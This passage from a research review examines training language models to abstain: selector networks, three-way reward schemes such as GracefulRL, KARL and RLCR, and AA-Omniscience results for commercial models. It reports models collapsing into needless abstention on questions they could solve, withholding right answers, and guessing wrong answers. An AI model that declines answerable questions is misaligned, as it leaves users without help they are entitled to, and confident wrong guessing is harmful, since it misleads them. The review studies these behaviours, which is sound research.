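Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network on the activity of the identified parts to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than those based on the model's own margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, and the overall accuracy implies that mistaken answers also fell, to about 25%. On two sets of questions not used to train the small network, it was more accurate than the margin for all twelve models tested, including two larger ones, by an average of 6.9 points.

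These experiments concern questions that lack an answer or necessary information. They don't show whether the same parts of the model respond when a question is answerable but the model is about to get it wrong. The closest evidence for that case is An and colleagues' probe, which predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be right. Nguyen and colleagues' small network reads the model's activity without changing its weights, so the model can still answer everything it could before.

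## Language models rewarded for giving up on problems they cannot solve

Developers who fine-tune a model on prepared examples of abstention must first sort questions into those it can and can't answer, and this sorting becomes outdated as the model learns. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this step. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If giving up is rewarded more than an error but less than a success, the model can learn from its own results which problems to give up on.

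### When an attempt is worth making

Right-or-wrong rewards favor guessing, as right-or-wrong exams do. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore use three rewards: 1 for success, 0 for an error, and c, between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know", restoring a database to its earlier state or handing the task to another model. If the chance of success is p, an attempt earns p on average and the fallback earns c, so the best policy is to attempt the problem when p exceeds c. This is Chow's rule with t = c.

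Other researchers give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. The two schemes are equivalent when λ = c/(1 − c), so a penalty of 1 point corresponds to c = 0.5.

*TIAR* (2026) criticizes this common choice for treating all questions as equally difficult. Its own reward for abstaining falls from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. An attempt earns −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, and when half the attempts succeed, attempting and abstaining both earn 0 on average. Attempting is therefore still the better option only when the chance of success is above 50%, but the difference in reward between the two options is larger on either side of that threshold.

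### How training collapses into abstention

Training often fails to find the best policy. Arora and colleagues show this with a maze game in which a small network can either look for the goal or take an open passage to a safe square. Every goal can be reached, so a skilled player would never need the safe square. With c set to 0.4, two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, taught the network within a few updates to go to the safe square every time.

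At the start, the network reached the goal in roughly 20% of attempts, so an attempt earned about 0.2 on average, while the fallback earned 0.4. Giving up would have been correct if the network's skill were fixed, but it was still learning, and once it stopped trying, it had no successes to learn from. It lost the chance to acquire an ability, and a comparison with its initial accuracy would not show that loss.

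Training doesn't correct the mistake because it pushes the network toward success only weakly when successes are rare. Suppose a network has one logit for each outcome, and J is its average reward. The gradient sets how strongly training pushes each logit. For success it is p(1 − J), where p is now the probability that the network succeeds. If the network falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time, J is 0.402 and the push toward success is only 0.006. It would be about ten times weaker if successes were ten times rarer. Arora and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the gradient vanishes in this way as any outcome nears certainty.

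Changing c didn't solve the problem with RLOO. With c at 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and made many errors; at 0.2, it soon stopped improving; and at every tested value from 0.3 upward, it collapsed. Rewarding the network for varying its actions didn't help either.

The same collapse occurs in language models. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, which compares each response with the model's other responses to the same question. Early in training, many of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions scored above the group average. The model therefore learned to abstain before it had learned to answer. If it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

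Developers often penalize a model for moving far from its original behavior, which might be expected to prevent this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Suppose the model answers a question with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and an answer has a chance q of being right. The push on v is then

s(1 − s) · [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

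Here v₀ is the original value of v, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. As answering becomes rare, s(1 − s) approaches zero and shrinks the whole expression, including the term that pulls v back toward v₀.

In this theory, a model with a separate v for each question would still settle close to Chow's rule. The collapse happens because questions share parameters, so training on the many questions where answering loses points also lowers v for those where it gains points. The average reward rises toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In Che and colleagues' experiments, language models stopped answering questions within ten updates, although they could still solve them.

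GRPO can also shift the confidence threshold away from the intended one, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If a group contains one answer and otherwise only abstentions, this division removes the size of the penalty and leaves only its sign. A penalty of 4.5 points, which should make the model answer only when it is more than 82% confident, then has the same effect as a penalty of 1 point, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

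Che and colleagues' law for the speed of the collapse doesn't cover an ordinary transformer, in which the same parameters determine both whether to answer and what to say. They experimented with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and did a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, which eventually began to answer again.

### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

Gao and colleagues' own method, KARL, rewards abstention only if no response in the group is right. If even one is right, abstaining earns as little as an error. An initial stage also trains the model on part of the data with right-or-wrong rewards, so that it learns to answer first. After training on Natural Questions, they tested the models on that dataset and on unfamiliar biomedical questions. The figures are percentages of all questions:

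| Training reward | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong | Biomedical, right | Biomedical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, told that it may abstain | 38.7 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 43.9 |
| Right or wrong | 56.3 | 43.7 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| Fixed three-way | 34.9 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 57.7 | 9.5 |

Compared with right-or-wrong training, the fixed three-way reward led to 27 fewer right answers and 30 fewer errors per 100 biomedical questions. KARL recovered 19 of those right answers but added 5 or 6 errors. On Natural Questions, it recovered only 8 right answers and added 5 errors.

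The three-way model may never have learned to give some of the missing answers, since right-or-wrong training raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3%. The table doesn't distinguish these from answers the model withheld, because the test didn't require the models to answer everything. KARL also trains the model to answer a question even if only one of eight attempts is right, which makes sense only when wrong answers do little harm.

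### An objective that preserves rare successes

Arora and colleagues keep the three outcomes but change what training maximizes. For each problem, their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error))

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, either by succeeding or by falling back. A logarithm changes steeply near zero, so success keeps its influence even when it is rare. In the example with 98% fallbacks, the push toward success is 0.59 instead of 0.006, and it stays close to 0.6 however rare success becomes.

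This objective leads to a slightly different policy from Chow's rule. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed probability q. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the model should always attempt the problem if q is at least c, and otherwise attempt it with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it would try 40% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would never try. The extra attempts cause errors, but they also give the model a chance to improve.

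Training estimates the objective from a sample of attempts. Suppose 32 attempts at a problem produce 1 success, 7 fallbacks and 24 errors. With c at 0.4 and the smoothing used for the language models, the success gets about eight times the weight of a fallback. If the attempts instead produce 16 successes and 8 fallbacks, each success gets only about three times the weight of a fallback.

If no sampled attempt succeeds, the first term contributes nothing, and the update only pushes the model from errors toward fallbacks. The proof that the gradient doesn't vanish applies to exact probabilities, so the model can still collapse when successes are too rare to appear in the sample. This happened in the maze game at c = 0.8, where GracefulRL collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but not with 64.

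### Competition mathematics

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with known answers. They used five values of c and added a sentence to each problem indicating how cautious to be, so a single model learned all five levels. At c = 0 the sentence was an instruction to always attempt an answer, and at c = 0.8 it was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

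They tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Moving from the boldest setting to the most cautious reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The model solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the boldest setting, so it lost at least about 15% of its successes (3.1/20.9) while avoiding 89% of its errors. If it sometimes abstained even at the boldest setting, it solved fewer problems there and lost a larger share of its successes.

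Both results come from the same network with different instructions, so the missing successes are probably withheld answers rather than lost ability. Comparing the c = 0 setting with a model that never learned to abstain would show whether the training itself reduced ability. Arora and colleagues plot both during training but don't give a figure for the difference.

Even in the cautious setting, with c = 0.8, the model answered too often to maximize its reward. It solved at most 17.8% of the problems and got 8.9% wrong, so at most two thirds of its answers were right, but 80% had to be right for answering to earn as much as abstaining. Its average reward was at most about 0.76, compared with 0.8 for always abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the cautious setting beats always abstaining only when the penalty for an error is less than 2 points.

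The model's written reasoning sometimes shows why it abstained. In a problem about drawing marbles from an urn, it derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3. It noted that this was impossible, repeated the calculation with the same result and answered "I don't know". The correct equation, 5(b − 2) = 3(r − 4) for r red and b blue marbles, is easy to solve. By checking its work, the model avoided giving a wrong answer to a problem it could perhaps have solved on another attempt.

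Arora and colleagues also tested whether this caution carried over to AbstentionBench, whose 20 datasets mostly concern other subjects, such as medicine, history and moral dilemmas. The model's F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary model of the same size. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions.

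The requested caution thus affects unfamiliar material too. But 44.7% of the test questions were unanswerable, so abstaining on every question would give an F1 score of about 0.62. The comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over the datasets, but it suggests that the model improves only modestly on always abstaining. F1 also doesn't count right answers, so it can't show whether the model still extrapolates well in these subjects.

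### Fewer errors and more successes in Minesweeper

In Minesweeper, caution increased the number of successes. The player reveals cells on a grid, and each safe cell shows how many mines are next to it. Revealing a mine ends the game with an error, revealing every safe cell is a success, and reaching the turn limit without hitting a mine counts as a fallback. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on boards with a limit of 8 turns and tested it on 500 new boards with a limit of 12. The results are percentages of games:

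| c | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| 0.25 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| 0.75 | 73.6 | 5.6 | 20.8 |

At c = 0.5, errors fell by 11 percentage points while fallbacks rose by only 1, so the model wasn't just giving up in games it would otherwise have lost. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe led it to positions from which it could finish the board more easily. They also found that the model trained at c = 0 made most of its errors late in the game, since it had nothing to lose by taking a risky move once it was unlikely to finish in time.

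The choice of boards favors this result. A program had checked that each board could be solved without guessing, so a careful player could always win without taking risks. On AIME, being careful doesn't help a model solve a problem it doesn't know how to solve, and only gives it a chance to abstain. The gain also comes from one training run at each value of c, and successes fell slightly at c = 0.25. With RLOO at c = 0.5, the model fell back in every game.

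### Passing the question on

Abstaining does less harm if something else can answer the question. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained several models with different penalties so that the cautious ones could pass questions to the bolder ones. They had first told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points, but the models still almost never abstained on school mathematics problems.

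The training experiments used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from the statements of five to seven people. Each model started from the same network with 1.7 billion parameters and was trained with a different value of λ (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20).

The published scores imply that the model trained at λ = 0 was right on about 84% of puzzles and wrong on 16%, while the model trained at λ = 5 was right on 66% and wrong on about 0.6%. The λ = 5 model is therefore better if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.2 points. In every pair of models, each did better than the other at some penalty, so together the models form a trade-off curve.

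At λ = 20, training collapsed and the model abstained on every puzzle. At λ = 10, the model abstained on about 90% of puzzles midway through training, then settled at about 40%. Training can therefore collapse temporarily even with an ordinary three-way reward.

In a cascade, the model that abstains most often tries each puzzle first. If it abstains, the puzzle passes to a model that abstains less often, and so on. With five models, the cascade was right on 88.1% of puzzles and wrong on 11.5%, using an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. The model that abstains least was right on about 85% by itself. Taking the majority answer from 64 of its attempts raised that to 88%, so the cascade's main advantage over voting was that it needed far fewer queries. The cascade also left almost no puzzles unanswered, although its first models abstained often.

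A single model can also retry the puzzles it abstained on. The λ = 1 model initially answered 77.5% of puzzles correctly and abstained on 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again after each abstention, for up to 64 attempts in total, it answered 92.5% correctly and abstained on only 0.5%. For every 100 puzzles, it now answered 19 that it had first declined, about 15 of them correctly and 4 incorrectly. The model could therefore solve most of the puzzles it had first declined. But it answered only when an attempt seemed convincing enough, so its accuracy might have been lower if it had been forced to answer the first time.

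Responses over a length limit received a penalty of 1.5λ, and the models with λ above zero learned to write shorter reasoning. This side effect reduced computation by 25% to 30% at moderate penalties, but it may also cause models to miss solutions to harder problems that they could have found with longer reasoning.

### Training a stated confidence instead

The model can also answer every question during training and leave abstention for later. In RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

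correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true chance. Users can later apply any threshold to q.

With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence can score higher than an honest attempt at a hard question. In a small prediction game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time, so its answers were useless even though its confidence was perfectly accurate. With the squared penalty, it answered 34.4% of the questions correctly.

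Since RLCR models always answer, their ordinary accuracy is also their forced-answer accuracy. The next table compares RLCR to right-or-wrong rewards on tasks the models weren't trained on. A ranking score of 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, right-or-wrong | Accuracy, RLCR | Ranking, right-or-wrong | Ranking, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
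| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.62 | 0.71 |

HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The ranking improved in all four comparisons, while accuracy on new tasks rose in two and fell in two, and the average change was close to zero. On the training tasks, RLCR was 0.2 to 0.9 points less accurate each time. Training a model to recognize its likely errors thus had little effect on its ability to generalize to new tasks.

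A formatting problem can easily look like lost ability. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on written analyses of uncertainty before the mathematics training, and its accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

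In Arora and colleagues' mathematics tests, GracefulRL solved more problems than RLCR with a threshold and had a lower error rate. The comparison is less convincing for the smaller model, because its RLCR version used only three confidence values (0, 0.1 and 0.2) on the training data. With the larger model, RLCR's accuracy on AIME peaked partway through training and then declined while its confidence estimates improved. A real training run with the squared penalty therefore may not preserve accuracy, even though the best policy under that penalty would.

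### Changing the model or filtering its answers

The selector that Terven and colleagues trained for Qwen3-14B filters answers without changing the model that produces them, so it can't reduce forced-answer accuracy. They also tried to teach the model itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning. The best version answered 27.6% of TriviaQA questions with an error rate of 22.1%. With the selector, the model answered 30.9% with an error rate of 14.5%.

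The models trained with reinforcement learning barely changed how often they answered when the prompt asked for more caution. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the best version answered only 2 percentage points fewer questions, as did a control version whose reward ignored the threshold. This may be partly because training compares each response's reward with those of the others in its group. If every response in the group is an answer rather than an abstention, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and the comparison cancels the change. A model that never abstains therefore gets no signal to start, just as a model that always abstains gets no signal to resume answering.

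These results favor the selector at a small budget, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is generally worse. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, the results varied between repetitions, and none of the differences between the four versions was statistically clear. The selector trained on all 2,000 questions and still took about a third as long per run.

### What the models can do when they must answer

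Damani and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether three-way training makes a model less able to answer questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, then told it never to abstain. It answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0% after right-or-wrong training. On six unfamiliar datasets, it scored 54%, compared with 53.9% after right-or-wrong training. The ranking improved from 0.50 to 0.61 on HotpotQA and from 0.50 to 0.59 on the other datasets.

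Learning to abstain lowered this model's accuracy by about one point on familiar questions and did not lower it on unfamiliar ones. The test covers one model and one value of c, in a run that didn't collapse. It also leaves out how often the model abstained when allowed to, so the number of right answers the model would have withheld is unknown.

These researchers trained only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a larger model might have enough early successes to avoid the collapse. The training also relies on a program to check whether each answer is correct, which a program cannot do for a legal opinion or a research plan.

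Rewards for giving up have not been tested on long tasks for software agents. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) takes a step in that direction by letting a model stop at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward. Arora and colleagues lacked the computing power to train coding agents, and the longest task they gave a language model was a game of 12 turns. A model can always fall back on saying "I don't know", but an agent that has changed a dozen files may make a mistake in restoring them. If restoring them works only 90% of the time, the average reward for giving up falls from c to 0.9c, so the agent should continue even at a somewhat lower chance of success.

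## The largest commercial models on questions of fact

Small models that learned to abstain usually gave fewer right answers, mostly because they also declined questions they could have answered. A much larger model might avoid this loss. It has stored more facts, so it can answer more questions, and it might also be better at recognizing those it can't. The leading commercial models offer a partial test, because a benchmark called AA-Omniscience counts both their right and wrong answers.

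### How the benchmark works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. To make sure the questions were hard, the company also tried them on models from many laboratories.

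Each question has one short answer, which the models must give from memory. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as wrong.

The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so it sets no confidence threshold, unlike the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose. A second model grades the answers, and its instructions treat some informative replies as abstentions. In one example, a model replies that it isn't aware who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, yet the reply counts as not attempted. Like DeclineCraft, the benchmark has no category for a useful but uncertain guess.

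A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and partly right answers and abstentions earn nothing. Per 100 questions,

score = right − wrong

This is Chow's rule with t = 0.5. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025. They suggest that a future version might reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower t to one third.

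The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers:

hallucination rate = wrong / (100 − right)

The published charts emphasize the score, the share of right answers and the hallucination rate, but any two of these determine the share of wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) board, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and got 79% of the questions right. It therefore got about 12% wrong (79 − 67). Its hallucination rate is the wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Rounding in the published figures could move this rate by about six points either way.

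### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The 57% rate for the best model on the leaderboard is less alarming than it sounds because it excludes the questions the model gets right. It therefore differs greatly from selective risk, the error rate among the answers given. The table compares the two measures for Fable 5.2 and four models from the first round of tests. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

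| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2025, but more than half of its answers were wrong. It declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but there were very few it could. Fable 5.2 has twice the hallucination rate, but only about one in eight of its answers is wrong.

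A model can raise its hallucination rate by answering correctly. If Fable 5.2 answered one more question per 100 correctly instead of abstaining, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would add 0.10 points to the index through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate, so a developer who cared only about the index would slightly prefer that the model abstain.

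The rate also favors models that know very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, once had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions therefore give a better comparison between models.

### Larger models know more

Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found a clear positive association between size and accuracy. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and size alone did not predict the score. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, scored higher than some models of similar size or larger. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that announced the benchmark, reports that Llama 3.1 405B also beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often. The DeclineCraft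 tests showed the same pattern.

Later models can be more accurate than their rivals but much less cautious. In an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% right, but it scored only 20, so about 37% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about two points less accurate but scored 33, with about 22% wrong. Per 100 questions, GPT-5.5 thus gave about two more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 15 more wrong ones.

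Claude Fable 5.1 later answered 67% of questions correctly and scored 43, which implies that it got 24% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its high setting, scored 44. Anthropic's models held the top three places for accuracy, so Astra can't have answered more than about 65% correctly, which means it got at most about 21% wrong. Astra gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but scored slightly higher because it made fewer errors.

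In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so Fable 5.2's 79% can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's 67%, and the improvement is probably larger than 12 points.

The comparison between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2 is rough because it spans both versions, but the difference is large. Right answers rose from 36 to 79 per 100, and wrong ones fell from 31 to 12. Changing the threshold could not do both, so the trade-off curve must have shifted. But the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 57%, so Fable 5.2 seems to make fewer errors mainly because it knows more, not because it is more likely to abstain when it doesn't know.

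The rate could also have risen because the questions a model still can't answer correctly are more deceptive. As a model learns more, the gaps in its knowledge that are easy to recognize may disappear, leaving questions on which it has a false belief or confuses two similar facts. It can abstain on these only if something in its processing indicates that its answer may be wrong.

### Three matched pairs

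Comparing closely related models reduces the differences in knowledge, though it doesn't remove them. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 with 56% right, and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 with 55% right. The other figures in the table, from Suprmind's compilation of benchmark results, compare two of OpenAI's Terra models and two settings of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. "Effort" is the amount of reasoning a model is set to do before it answers. Artificial Analysis' own board also lists a rate of 4% for Carbon at medium effort, but the remaining compiled figures deserve more caution. All figures are per 100 questions, and the wrong answers are calculated from the published rates or scores.

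| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 49 | 2 | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58 | 5 | 37 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18 fewer wrong answers than its predecessor and only one fewer right answer. Its hallucination rate fell from about 91% to about 50%. If it had declined 19 of the questions its predecessor had answered, chosen at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers, because 58% of its predecessor's answers were right. So it must have been selective about which questions to decline, unless it had also gained a lot of new knowledge.

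The published totals show only the net change in right answers, so new knowledge could hide a larger loss. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned the answers to eight more questions but withheld nine that its predecessor answered correctly, its total would still have fallen by only one.

The totals also change slightly over time. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, three points below the later figure. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the model that grades the answers, which the company says had little effect on most models' rankings in its general index. A difference of one or two points between successive models may still come from grading, but a drop of 18 errors per 100 is much too large for that.

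The gain is clearer in the Terra models. GPT-5.6 Terra had a hallucination rate of 89.4%, meaning that when it didn't give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. The rate for GPT-6.1 Terra was 34.5%. Right answers rose from 42.3% to 47.6%, while wrong ones fell from 51.6% to 18.1%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the score rose from −9 to about 30. Raising a confidence threshold can remove errors but can't add right answers, so the newer model has more knowledge or ranks its answers better, and probably both.

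This result shows that a model can abstain more than its predecessor and still give at least as many right answers. But GPT-6.1 Terra left 34 questions per 100 unanswered or only partly answered, compared with 6 for the older model, and it would surely have got some of those right by guessing. The comparison also doesn't show what the newer model would have scored with the same general training but without whatever made it more cautious.

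### More reasoning, more answers

The two settings of Gemini 4 Carbon allow a closer comparison because the model is the same. At medium effort, it answered 48.9% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, so it got about 2.1% of all questions wrong. At high effort, it answered 58.3% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11.4%, so it got about 4.8% wrong. High effort therefore produced about 9.4 more right answers and 2.6 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

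About 78% of these additional answers were right. If a right answer earns one point, they are worth having when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 3.6 points, the ratio of the 9.4 gain in right answers to the 2.6 rise in wrong ones. Above that penalty, medium effort is the better setting. At medium effort, the model had left out many answers it could produce, so these omissions can't count as lost ability.

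They may not all be withheld answers in the usual sense either. The model might have had the right answer at medium effort and declined to give it, or it might have found the answer only by reasoning for longer. For example, recalling a related case could help it retrieve the name of a court decision. Making the model answer every question at medium effort would separate these possibilities. If its accuracy rose to 58%, it had been withholding answers, and if it stayed near 49%, the extra reasoning had supplied them.

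More reasoning effort doesn't always lead to more errors. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77% of questions correctly at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum. Its scores were 64, 65 and 67, so wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13% throughout. The extra reasoning seems to have helped the model answer more questions correctly without making it guess more. The gain is small, but only about 21% of questions were left to improve on.

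Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is the better model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives about 30 more right answers than Carbon at medium effort and 10 more wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty is less than about 3 points. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29, and Carbon at medium effort would score about 30. The board's ranking reflects a penalty of one point, which would be far too low for a drug dose and perhaps too high for a list of ideas to check.

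### Does Gemini 4 Argon withhold right answers?

Another way to look for withheld answers is to compare models on two tests of similar knowledge. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon score almost the same on it, 75.8% and 75.6%. On AA-Omniscience, however, Astra answers 61.6% of questions correctly and Argon 48.3%. Argon at high effort has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gets only about 2% of all questions wrong and leaves about half unanswered or partly answered.

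If the two models have about the same amount of factual knowledge, as SimpleQA Verified suggests, Argon withholds around 13 right answers per 100 questions. That would be a large loss, but it would be a mistake only if Argon could identify which of its guesses were likely to be right. The 13 would be scattered among about 50 unanswered questions, so answering all 50 would add 13 right answers and 37 wrong ones, and lower the score by 24.

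There are several other explanations:

- Argon may know as much trivia as Astra but less law, medicine or software engineering. Models from three different laboratories led the six subject areas in the first round of AA-Omniscience, so such differences are common.
- Astra may have more recent knowledge. Its Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* page puts the limit at April 2026. But Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the original questions first became answerable in 2025, so this could explain much of the gap only if the questions added in October are newer.
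- The original SimpleQA questions have been public since 2024. Both models may have encountered many of the answers in training, which would make their scores more alike than their knowledge.
- The conditions may differ. If Astra's 61.6% came from the original questions and Argon's 48.3% from the harder October set, part of the gap would come from the questions, and different effort settings could have a similar effect.

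Withholding is still a plausible part of the explanation. Argon's low error rate shows that it is very cautious, and Carbon, from the same family, gave many more right answers when it reasoned for longer. Instructing Argon to give its best guess on every AA-Omniscience question would test this directly. When Kalai and colleagues ran a similar test on SimpleQA, they found that GPT-5-mini had withheld fairly few right answers. Argon may have withheld more, since it is much more accurate, but we can't tell how many from its AA-Omniscience result alone.

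### Reasoning training and abstention

Evidence from 2025 suggested that improving models' reasoning would make them worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise or outdated information, and others are subjective or leave out necessary details. For example, the researchers took school mathematics problems and removed a fact needed to solve them. They measured how often each model recognized the defect instead of giving a definite answer.

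Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning a model for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasizes. A carefully written prompt made models abstain more, but the researchers concluded that it didn't enable them to reason about their own uncertainty.

One likely cause of the decline is the kind of problem used in reasoning training. If every problem has a definite answer and only that answer earns a reward, the model never benefits from noticing that a problem lacks a necessary fact, and it may learn to fill in the fact instead. If so, the rewards caused the decline, and reasoning itself could still help a model abstain.

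Later results support this interpretation. Arora and colleagues trained a small model with rewards for giving up, and it became more willing to abstain on AbstentionBench too, although it still reasoned before answering. Among commercial models, a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 once had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 17%. Gemini 4 Argon now has a rate of 4% at high effort. Evidently, a model trained to reason can still abstain often.

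The older pattern hasn't disappeared. Carbon's hallucination rate almost tripled from medium to high effort, and GPT-5.5 guessed at most of the questions it couldn't answer, even at its highest settings. AA-Omniscience's questions all have answers, so it tests whether a model abstains when it hasn't learned a fact, whereas AbstentionBench often tests whether a model abstains because the question is flawed. A model can improve at one without improving at the other, so Argon's low hallucination rate doesn't show that it would detect a missing number in a mathematics problem.

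### Recalling facts and extrapolating

The commercial results are weaker evidence than the small experiments about whether abstention training harms generalization, even though the commercial models are far more capable. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro may differ in training data, size and reasoning methods as well as in how readily they abstain. The laboratories don't publish how they trained these models to abstain, or release versions without that training. A gain from better data could therefore hide a loss from abstention training, as the Terra results illustrate.

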